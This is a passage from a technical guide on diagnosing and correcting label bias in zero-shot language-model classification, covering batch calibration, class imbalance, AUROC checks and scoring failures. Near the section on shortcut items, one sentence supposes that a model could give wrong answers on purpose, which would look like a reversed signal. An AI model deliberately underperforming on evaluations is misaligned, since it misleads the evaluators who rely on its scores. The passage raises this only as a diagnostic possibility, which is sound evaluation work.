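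RBCorr was only about a point better than batch calibration on the first six sets, although it used 100 labelled questions. We should expect this small gap because Bhatt and Ivanova balanced all of their test sets. On a balanced set, the average over unlabelled questions estimates nearly the same number as the average over a balanced labelled sample. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about test sets with unequal classes, where labels should help most.

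Guo and Yuan also used balanced sets of queries. Batch calibration balanced all 45 of their lopsided cases and restored accuracy in 36. Contextual calibration repaired 16, and a variant of the PMI correction, which subtracts the gap for the same query without worked examples, repaired only 4. These two corrections, which use weaker estimates, also spoiled some of the 41 cases that had been fine. Contextual calibration spoiled 2 and the PMI variant spoiled 5.

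To check these results, Guo and Yuan repeated the test with three new pairs of label words. Batch calibration balanced the answers in all 298 lopsided cases, restored accuracy in 207 of them (69%), and harmed none of the healthy ones. In the other 31%, accuracy was still too low to count as repaired.

### What happens when the classes are not equally common?

The first three rules attribute any imbalance in the scores to label bias. If positive reviews really are rarer than negative ones, the average evidence is negative, and subtracting the average gap removes part of the signal along with the offset. In the worked example, with a share π of positive reviews and an offset b,

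average gap = b + 2π − 1

On a 30/70 set the last two terms come to −0.4, so batch calibration puts the threshold 0.4 too low. The balanced threshold does worse. It labels half the reviews "Positive", so if only 30 of 100 are positive, at least 20 labels are wrong and accuracy can't exceed 80%.

| Positive reviews | Offset removed exactly | Balanced threshold | Batch calibration | Answers matched to the true shares |
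| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 40% | 84.1% | 81.9% | 82.7% | 84.6% |
| 30% | 84.1% | 76.1% | 78.4% | 85.9% |
| 10% | 84.1% | 59.4% | 61.8% | 92.2% |

When 30% of the reviews are positive, forcing a 50/50 split lowers accuracy by 8 points compared with removing the offset exactly. When 10% are positive, the loss is almost 25 points. Mild imbalance does little harm, and wrongly assuming balanced classes can still be better than leaving a large offset in place. On the 30/70 set, an offset of 2 towards the rare class gives 41.1% accuracy, and the balanced threshold raises this to 76.1%. But with an offset of 1 towards the common class, the same correction lowers accuracy from 83.4% to 76.1%.

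Zhou and colleagues' zero-shot results fit this pattern. Batch calibration lowered accuracy most on CommitmentBank, where one of the three labels is right for only 9% of the items. Accuracy there fell from 85.7% to 67.9%, or from 48 to 38 right answers out of 56. It also fell by 2.5 points on BoolQ, which has a 62/38 label split, and by about 4 points each on QQP and MRPC, a dataset for detecting paraphrases.

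In *Beyond Prompting*, Fei, Meng and colleagues (2022) objected to the assumption of equal classes before batch calibration existed. They cut one class of IMDb reviews to sizes between 90% and 1% of the original and tested KPT, a prompting method whose calibration assumes equal classes. On the full, balanced set, KPT had been slightly more accurate than their own method (91.6% against 91.0%), but its accuracy fell towards 50% as one class shrank. This was unavoidable, because a model that splits its answers evenly can get at most about 51% right when one class is 1% of the data.

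Their alternative has a weaker preference for balanced classes. It groups the texts by meaning, then estimates each class's share as if there were one imaginary text for every real one, spread evenly over the classes. The estimate is about halfway between the observed share and an equal share, so if there are two classes and one has 10% of the texts, its estimate is about 30%. The method did better than KPT on every unbalanced version of the data. But it doesn't use label words' probabilities, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the weaker preference for balance.

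The assumption affects probes too. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out that Burns and colleagues designed their probe for balanced training sets, which evaluators often can't obtain in practice. For example, if the goal is to detect malicious code, most available examples will be harmless. Canavan and colleagues trained probes on command sequences of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe, and on mathematical solutions of which anywhere from 0% to 100% were correct. None of the unsupervised methods they tried worked reliably on the imbalanced sets.

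### Replies to the objection

RBCorr avoids the problem by using a class-balanced calibration set. Half of the calibration questions have the answer "Yes" whatever the share in the test set, so the average evidence is about zero and the estimate contains only the offset. This is the column with 84.1% in every row of the table above. The method needs labels, and building a balanced set takes more of them as one class becomes rarer. If 1% of the inputs are positive, an evaluator would have to label about 5,000 random inputs to find 50 positives.

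Zhou and colleagues also use labels, but to decide how much to correct. They multiply the average score by a strength factor before subtracting it, where 0 means no correction and 1 means full batch calibration. They choose the factor with 128 labelled examples per class. With one worked example per class in the prompt, this raised PaLM 2-S's accuracy from 75.0% to 83.9% on CommitmentBank and from 68.6% to 74.3% on MRPC. The average gain over 13 datasets was only 1.0 percentage point.

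Estienne and colleagues' reply needs the class shares but no labelled texts. They first average the label probabilities over unlabelled inputs to get the model's implicit share for each class, then compute

corrected p(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × expected share of y / model's average probability of y

If the expected shares are equal, this method is close to the earlier rules. If the evaluator knows that 30% of reviews are positive, the formula can use that figure. In the worked example, matching the answers to the true shares of a 30/70 set gives 85.9% accuracy. This is better than removing the offset exactly, because a threshold that accounts for the class mix favours the common class when the evidence is weak. Estienne and colleagues took the shares from labelled training data in their experiments, and concede that this version is arguably no longer unsupervised.

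An evaluator who doesn't know the class shares could try to estimate them from the test data. The standard method is an expectation-maximisation algorithm that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002. As described in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019), it works as follows:

1. Start with the class shares in the classifier's training data.
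2. Multiply each input's class probabilities by the ratio of the current estimated share to the training share, and rescale them to add up to one.
3. Average the new probabilities over all test inputs to get a new estimate of the shares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Expectation-maximisation suits a classifier with a labelled training set, where an evaluator can check that the probabilities are accurate before the class mix changes. A zero-shot prompt has no such training set, and the accuracy of its probabilities is in doubt. Suppose the average probability of "Positive" over the test inputs is 70%. Batch calibration would treat most of the excess over 50% as bias and make "Positive" less likely. Expectation-maximisation that starts from equal shares would estimate after one round that 70% of the reviews are positive. Later rounds start from this higher share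 and can only raise the estimate, so the algorithm ends up adding at least log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, to every gap. With the signal of the worked example and a balanced set, the estimate would climb to 100%, and the model would answer "Positive" every time. The average alone can't show which of these opposite corrections is right.

If the gaps form two well-separated humps, the size of each hump shows how common each class is, whatever the offset. This works only when the signal is strong. In the worked example, the two classes overlap so much that the gaps form a single hump at any class mix.

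Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the one direct test with language models in *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning*, using prompts with worked examples. They estimated a model's implicit class shares by having it write 100 new inputs and averaging its label probabilities for them. They also tried to estimate the true shares with expectation-maximisation and a related method. Their estimates of the true shares were so unstable that accuracy ended up lower than with no correction, so they went back to assuming equal shares. In the preprint, they call this assumption the main limitation of their work and say that it doesn't hold in general.

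### One offset for every input

All four rules subtract the same amount from every gap, so they can't help when the offset changes with the input. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) tested such a case in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. Six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families judged whether solutions to maths problems were correct. Each solution was followed by a sentence of opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct". The opinions in the test set were strongly linked to the labels, in a direction that misled the models.

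Without fine-tuning, the models' average AUROC was 0.113. Batch calibration and contextual calibration both left it at 0.113, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change the order of the inputs. Applying batch calibration separately to each group of inputs with the same opinion raised it to 0.489, which is no better than guessing.

The separate corrections probably fell short because the classes were unequal. Each opinion came with the same label about 95% of the time, so subtracting the average gap for that opinion removed most of the evidence along with the offset. In the worked example, subtracting the averages of two groups with 95/5 and 5/95 class mixes leaves an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.92 for the signal itself. On a second task, telling lawyers' biographies from paralegals', correcting separately for men and women lowered the AUROC from 0.762 to 0.564.

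Matton and colleagues got a better result, an AUROC of 0.609, by showing the model each solution with each of the three possible opinions and averaging its predictions. This method requires the evaluator to know in advance which feature of the input causes the bias.

### Does it still count as zero-shot?

Zhou and colleagues describe batch calibration as zero-shot, which is accurate when the prompt contains no labelled examples. But the answer to each question depends on the other questions in the batch. Guo and Yuan call such methods transductive and treat batch calibration as a way to locate the bias, not as a fix for a deployed system.

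Outside benchmarks, someone with a single review to classify has no batch to average over. Zhou and colleagues suggest a running average for systems that receive inputs over time, though the first corrections will be rough. The correction can also go wrong when the class mix changes. In the worked example, if the share of positive reviews rises from 50% to 70%, the average gap rises by 0.4, and the rule gradually subtracts this real change as if it were bias. In their reported experiments, Zhou and colleagues computed the average after the model had scored the whole test set.

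Equal class shares are also information about the labels. The designers of a balanced benchmark looked at the labels to balance it, so an evaluator who forces equal predictions is using that information. A model whose scores carry no information still gets about 50% on a balanced set after the correction, but the correction can make a model look more useful than it would be on data with an unknown mix of classes. The 67.2% accuracy of Burns and colleagues' baseline is best understood as what the models could do when the evaluator already knows that half of the answers are "Yes".

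RBCorr goes further, because its 100 labelled questions are effectively training data. An evaluator could also use that many labels to choose the threshold that maximises accuracy directly, so labelled threshold selection is the fairer comparison for RBCorr.

### Why do corrections rarely transfer?

If an offset were a stable property of a model, an evaluator could measure it once on labelled data and reuse it. Bhatt and Ivanova tested this by applying the correction from one combination of model, dataset and prompt format to another that differed in only one of the three. They counted a transfer as successful if it achieved at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction produced by the second combination's own correction.

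| What differed | Pairs tested | Successful transfers | Average accuracy change, all pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset | 912 | 21.9% | +1.3 points |
| Model | 1,008 | 10.4% | −0.1 points |
| Prompt format | 624 | 10.4% | 0.0 points |

The test was fairly easy because it transferred corrections only between models of the same family and between datasets with the same type of question. But requiring a borrowed correction to keep 80% of the accuracy change is strict where there is little to gain. RBCorr changed Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU by less than a point, so whether a borrowed correction meets the criterion there is largely luck. The average accuracy changes don't depend on this criterion, and they are close to zero for transfer between models and between prompts.

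The offset combines the model's preference for the label words, the effect of the rest of the prompt, and the associations of the subject matter. A new dataset mainly changes the last of these, which may be why corrections still worked after a change of dataset about twice as often as after the other two changes. The prompt's effect can depend on details a reader would hardly notice. Guo and Yuan found that a space after the final "Answer:" changed how the models split the text into tokens there, which also changed the direction of the bias.

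A borrowed correction with the wrong sign is worse than none, because it adds to the offset instead of removing it. That risk is rarely worth taking when a batch of test inputs is available. Batch calibration uses scores the model has already produced, so it needs no additional passes through the model, while contextual calibration takes three for each prompt and domain-context calibration takes 20.

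## How can an evaluator tell label bias from other causes of a below-chance score?

A below-chance score can have several causes, and each needs a different fix. Moving the decision threshold corrects an offset in the label scores, but it doesn't fix a scoring script that fails to parse the answers, and it can lower accuracy further if the signal is reversed. The checks in the table distinguish these causes on a two-class test, and most need only outputs the evaluator already has.

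| Check | Offset | No signal | Reversed signal | Unreadable outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs that match no label | few | few | few | many |
| Predicted share | far from the true share | anything | anything | too low for both labels |
| Sum of the two recalls | 100% or more | about 100% | below 100% | below 100% |
| AUROC of the log-odds gap | above 0.5 | about 0.5 | below 0.5 | depends on the signal |
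| Swapping the answer words | errors move to the other class | no clear pattern | errors on both classes either way | little change |

If a model ignores its input, its recalls for the classes add up to 100%. A very strong offset gives nearly the same sum, so the evaluator also needs the AUROC to tell the two apart.

### Outputs that the scorer can't read

The easiest check is to read some of the answers that the script marked wrong. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) describe a fault in their own scoring. On ARC-Challenge, where chance is about 25%, five small open models averaged between 70.5% and 89.7% on prompts that didn't ask for reasoning. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell to between 9.8% and 19.8%. The script accepted an answer only if the output, or its last line, began with the right letter, but the models opened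 with words like "Let" or "First" and gave the letter in the middle of a sentence. A script that searched backwards for a letter standing alone scored the same outputs at 47.2% to 71.2%. Forcing each model to end its reasoning with a single letter gave an average of 80.8%, about the same as the prompts without reasoning.

Their results also include a below-chance score that is harder to explain. Moving the instruction away from the review lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy on SST-2 from 88.4% to 43.4%. With 500 reviews, that is about three standard errors below 50%. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that a model may treat a lone sentence as text to continue and so output no label, but they didn't test this.

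A parser can also get the predicted share wrong. In one of Guo and Yuan's conditions, LLaDA answered "ancient" to all 200 queries, but a parser that read only the first token recorded a share of 0% because the tokenizer splits the word into "an" and "cient". *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that some fine-tuned models answered true/false questions with a number. Such answers can push accuracy below 50% even when the model has learned the task.

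### Predicted shares and the right reference score

Accuracy alone can't reveal label bias on a balanced set, because always giving the same answer and guessing at random both have an expected accuracy of 50%. Guo and Yuan therefore classify each condition by both its accuracy and how the model's predictions are split between the two answers. A condition counts as collapsed if the model gives one answer to at least 80% of the queries and accuracy is 60% or lower. It counts as healthy if the split is within 15 percentage points of even and accuracy is at least 85%.

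A confusion matrix, which counts the true labels against the predicted ones, shows the same thing class by class. When a paper reports only accuracy, a score that exactly equals one class's share of the test set is a clue that the model predicted only that class. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) repeated an older experiment that trained RoBERTa on RTE sentences with the nouns removed. The published score was 47.3%, or 131 of 277 items, which is also the number of entailment items. They concluded that the original model had probably predicted a single class. Their three runs averaged 62.9%.

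A random guesser would get exactly 131 items right about 3% of the time, so one match could be luck. But the older study reported 47.3% again when the test sentences had no nouns either, and a second coincidence is much less likely. The 95% Wilson interval around the score runs from 41.5% to 53.2%, which includes 50%, so it would not have revealed the problem. An evaluator should compare the interval with uniform chance and with both constant-answer scores, and then look at the predictions.

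### How large is the average gap?

If the label probabilities are available, an evaluator can use the average log-odds gap to look for signs of collapse without generating any answers. Guo and Yuan flagged a condition when the average gap was more than 3 in either direction, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.95 for the favoured label. They compared the flags with the models' written answers in 1,502 conditions, counting a condition as collapsed if the model gave the same answer to at least 80% of the queries. Of the flagged conditions, 92.5% had collapsed (precision), and the flag caught 84.7% of all collapsed conditions (recall).

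Guo and Yuan's error counts imply about 64 false alarms, so roughly 930 of the 1,502 conditions must have been collapsed. As a baseline, flagging every condition would have had a precision of about 62%. Precision ranged from 77% to 99%, and recall from 52% to 95%, depending on the threshold (from 2 to 5) and how strictly collapse was defined.

A fixed threshold ignores how much the gaps vary between inputs. In the earlier example with a signal of +1 or −1, an offset of 2 makes the model give one answer 92% of the time, but the average gap is only 2, below the threshold of 3, so the test would miss the bias. Comparing the average gap with the standard deviation of the gaps would catch such cases. Nearly all of the 1,502 conditions had worked examples in the prompt, and all used balanced queries, so the threshold is largely untested for zero-shot prompts and untested for unbalanced queries.

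### What the AUROC adds

A high AUROC with low accuracy means the scores rank the inputs well but the threshold is in the wrong place. An AUROC near 0.5 means no threshold would help much. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the signal is reversed, or the offset varies with an input feature linked to the wrong class.

Small test sets make the AUROC noisy. For scores that carry no signal, its standard error is √((n₊ + n₋ + 1)/(12 n₊n₋)), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative items. With 75 of each, the standard error is 0.047, so an AUROC of 0.42 is weak evidence of a reversal. With 500 of each, it is 0.018, and the same AUROC is strong evidence.

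Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report these measures for several models before and after removing the nouns from RTE items. Their "centred accuracy" is accuracy after subtracting each answer's average score, as in batch calibration. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Share of the most common answer | Raw accuracy | Centred accuracy | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51% → 90% | −35.7 | −25.3 | −24.0 |
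| Muse Glimmer 30B | 64% → 99% | −32.5 | −25.6 | −28.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 62% → 60% | −21.7 | −23.5 | −23.3 |

OLMo's answers stayed about as balanced as before, and all three measures fell by similar amounts, so it lost information without gaining an offset. Qwen also lost information, but about 10 points of its drop in raw accuracy came from a new preference for one answer. Muse Glimmer's raw accuracy fell to 48.4%, which is below chance and close to the 47.3% it would get by always answering "yes". Its accuracy after centring was about 60%, so it still had a weak signal that the raw score did not show.

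Bhatt and Ivanova diagnose label bias by correcting for it. If accuracy rises, the bias was hiding some of the model's ability. If it doesn't, the evaluator can rule out label bias and look for other problems. This works best when the evaluator has confirmed that the correction balanced the answers, since a failed correction also leaves accuracy unchanged.

### Swapped words and reversed answer keys

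An evaluator can reverse the question, as Huang did with the moral dilemmas, and ask "Is this review negative?" instead of "Is this review positive?". If the model calls too many reviews positive with both questions, its bias is toward the positive class rather than the word "Yes".

An evaluator has to compare answers item by item, because changes can cancel out in the total score. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), GPT-4o answered 39 of 50 questions correctly both before and after relabelling, but five right answers had become wrong and five wrong ones right. The paper also recommends repeating the unchanged prompt, to measure how often answers change without relabelling. The same idea applies to multiple-choice tests. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024) found that shuffling the options among the letters could lower scores on MMLU.

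Reversing the labels is a poor test for label bias. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gave small models examples that labeled positive reviews "NEG" and negative ones "POS", and the models failed to adopt the reversed labels. A model can fail this test because it relies on the words' usual meanings, even if it has no bias toward either label.

A reversed answer key can also cause a below-chance score, turning an accuracy of 80% into 20% and an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1. Checking a few items by hand should be enough to find it. It is harder to spot a model that doesn't follow the meanings assigned to the labels. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) used a model to judge candidate answers, with the letters A and B standing for "correct" and "incorrect". When the researchers switched the letters, the ranking of the candidates tended to reverse, with a median rank correlation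 of −0.632. The scores had looked stable because the median change in probability was only 0.023.

A constant preference for the letter A can't explain this, because it would shift all the candidates equally and leave their order alone. The ranking would reverse if the model chose between the letters without taking account of what they stood for. If z₁ and z₂ are the log-odds of "correct" under the two mappings, then

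signal = ½ (z₁ + z₂)

mapping bias = ½ (z₁ − z₂)

Across 136 pairs, the median bias was 0.25, but in the most extreme 5% of pairs it exceeded 1.39 in either direction, which is comparable to the range of the signal. Averaging the two mappings removes this bias but requires a second call for each item.

### Inputs with nothing to classify

Testing the model on a content-free input such as "N/A" can support a diagnosis of label bias if the model favours the same label that it overuses on real inputs. A balanced result doesn't rule out label bias, because the preference may come from the subject of the texts, as with GPT-J's preference for "hate" on tweets.

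Removing only part of the input can give a misleading picture of label bias, because the model may still be able to answer from what remains. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from biomedical yes/no questions but kept the questions. As the evidence got worse, most of the models increasingly answered "yes". They still got 97% to 100% of the "yes" items right, and nearly all of their losses were on "no" items. The shift towards "yes" was real, but the models were not simply defaulting to it. Without any evidence, they kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance AUROC, probably because they had learned many of the answers in training.

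### Test items that punish a shortcut

Some benchmarks contain items on which an easy shortcut gives the wrong answer. The best-known example is HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) lists the three shortcuts that HANS targets. One is to assume that a sentence follows from another that contains all its words. "The lawyer was advised by the judge" contains every word of "The lawyer advised the judge", but doesn't imply it.

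A model that relies on word overlap between premise and hypothesis will look as if it has a label bias. Fine-tuned models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS items, which the paper attributes to word overlap. Since half of the items are entailments, this caps accuracy at about 55%. To tell the two causes apart, an evaluator can run the same prompt on ordinary sentence pairs. A preference for the word "entailment" would show up there too, while word overlap should matter much less when the non-entailed hypotheses share fewer words with their premises.

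Recent models handle inference well when the usual cues are missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 148 new items without the best-known cues, and eight models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, scored between 93% and 98%. However, these items only remove cues, while HANS uses items where the cue suggests the wrong answer.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, produced more extreme cases. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes 11 such tasks. In one, called hindsight neglect, the model must say whether a bet was worth taking given its odds. In the prompt's examples, good bets always win and bad ones always lose, but the final question breaks that pattern. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that Google's PaLM models scored 46.7%, 20.0%, 44.8% and 88.3% on this task, from smallest to largest. On pattern matching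 suppression, where the model must break a repeating pattern, the three larger PaLM models scored at most 0.1%. A fixed preference for one word can't cause scores this low unless that word is wrong on practically every item.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) ran nine of these tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. Longer reasoning mostly raised accuracy or left it unchanged, but it could still lower accuracy sharply on new tasks with distracting details. On questions that asked for a count of two items and included five irrelevant maths puzzles, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest. The answer to these questions is always 2, so the errors can't come from a preference among fixed labels.

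A model could also give wrong answers on purpose, which would look like a reversed signal if it knew the right ones.

### A worked diagnosis: anomalies in computer logs

Patel and colleagues tested whether label bias explained why models flagged either nearly all or almost no log excerpts as anomalous. Their study shows how the checks work together and where they can leave the cause uncertain.

At first, the parser rejected valid answers from Mistral-Small if the model wrote anything before the structured part. After a fix, only 0.2% of 10,800 responses were unreadable, so parsing errors can't explain the lopsided answers.

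The predicted shares showed that the preference depends on the prompt. Mistral-Small flagged almost everything in three log sets when it had no examples. With two fixed examples, both main models flagged too few logs in HDFS and OpenStack, in one case only 1.6%. The labels and the type of log were the same, so a fixed preference for one answer word can't explain both results.

Patel and colleagues tested for known label-bias mechanisms by applying contextual and batch calibration to the answer probabilities. Neither made much difference overall, and batch calibration raised the number of lopsided combinations from five of eight to six when the prompt had no examples. Adding similar past excerpts with their correct labels to the prompt, however, left none lopsided. Patel and colleagues concluded that correcting a fixed preference does not reproduce the effect of retrieved examples.

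That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that label bias was absent. The result for batch calibration is odd, because subtracting the average gap balanced all 45 of Guo and Yuan's lopsided cases. A few extreme gaps could have pulled the average far from most of the others, or the correction could have been faulty. The AUROC for each combination would have shown whether the probabilities contained a usable signal, but the study reports only how many combinations were lopsided.

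The retrieved examples also do more than shift the threshold, since they tell the model which labels similar excerpts had. The published shares and F1 scores give these accuracies for the two models that Patel and colleagues ran once each:

| Log set | Claude Haiku 4.5, no examples → retrieved examples | Llama 3.1 70B, no examples → retrieved examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BGL | 58.0% → 93.3% | 58.7% → 90.0% |
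| Thunderbird | 64.0% → 91.3% | 68.0% → 82.0% |
| HDFS | 54.7% → 51.3% | 52.0% → 55.3% |
| OpenStack | 46.7% → 55.3% | 48.7% → 65.3% |

On BGL and Thunderbird, the zero-shot answers already suggested that an offset was hiding a useful signal. On HDFS, accuracy stayed near 50% even with examples, probably because HDFS labels apply to whole blocks of data. A block's log lines can be far apart, so a five-line excerpt may not contain the evidence for its label, and no correction to the answers would fix that. Claude's F1 on HDFS rose from 0.261 to 0.342 because it flagged more excerpts, but its accuracy fell.

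### When the provider doesn't expose probabilities

Without a model's probabilities, an evaluator can still count answers, swap label words and try content-free inputs, but can't compute the AUROC directly or subtract an average score. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could therefore report only raw accuracy for Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did return scores, and on MNLI without nouns it kept 22% of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy but 49% by centred accuracy.

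Sampling the same answer repeatedly gives a rough estimate of its probability. But an answer with a probability of 0.95 will appear in all ten of ten samples 60% of the time, so a few samples can't rank the inputs that a biased model labels most consistently. Asking the model for a confidence rating takes less compute but can fail. With one prompt wording, Karmakar and Chatterjee could extract a rating from only 0.2% of Mistral 7B's responses on SST-2.

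An evaluator can also calculate AUROC without probabilities by comparing inputs in pairs. Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025), in *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, asked models which of two texts was more likely to belong to the positive class. They turned the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess, and calculated the AUROC from the ratings. Each round takes about as much compute as classifying every text once, and the results levelled off after 10 to 20 rounds.

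One case from Yoon and colleagues shows the pattern expected from an offset. Llama 3.2 3B judged whether study abstracts supported scientific claims, with 49.1% accuracy. Its precision and recall imply that about 26% of the claims were supported and that the model answered "TRUE" for about 76% of all claims. Always answering "FALSE" would have scored about 74%. The pairwise tournament gave an AUROC of 0.852, and the best threshold on its ratings gave 82.3% accuracy. That accuracy is optimistic because they used the labels to choose the threshold and the number of rounds. The AUROC shows that the model can rank the claims by comparing pairs. Since that is a different task from answering yes or no, it doesn't show that the model's yes/no scores ranked them well.

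Accuracy fell to 44.3% when the prompt warned that a wrong "TRUE" was worse than a wrong "FALSE", so the warning was not an adequate replacement for a threshold.

### What a report should state

A paper that reports a zero-shot score should give enough detail for a reader to repeat these checks:

- accuracy before and after calibration, with the number of test items
- the share of each class in the test set and the share of each label in the predictions, including outputs that match no label
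- how the evaluator estimated the offset, for example from placeholders, from the test inputs or from labelled data, and what class shares the method assumed
- the AUROC, if scores are available
- the exact prompt and label words, and the rule that turns an output into a label

Uncalibrated accuracy belongs in the report even if calibration improves it, because it is what a user gets by applying the prompt to a single input. Calibrated accuracy depends on extra information that a user may not have. Patel and colleagues recommend giving the predicted share next to F1. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend keeping the full text of every output, which let them rescore the ARC-Challenge answers without running the models again.
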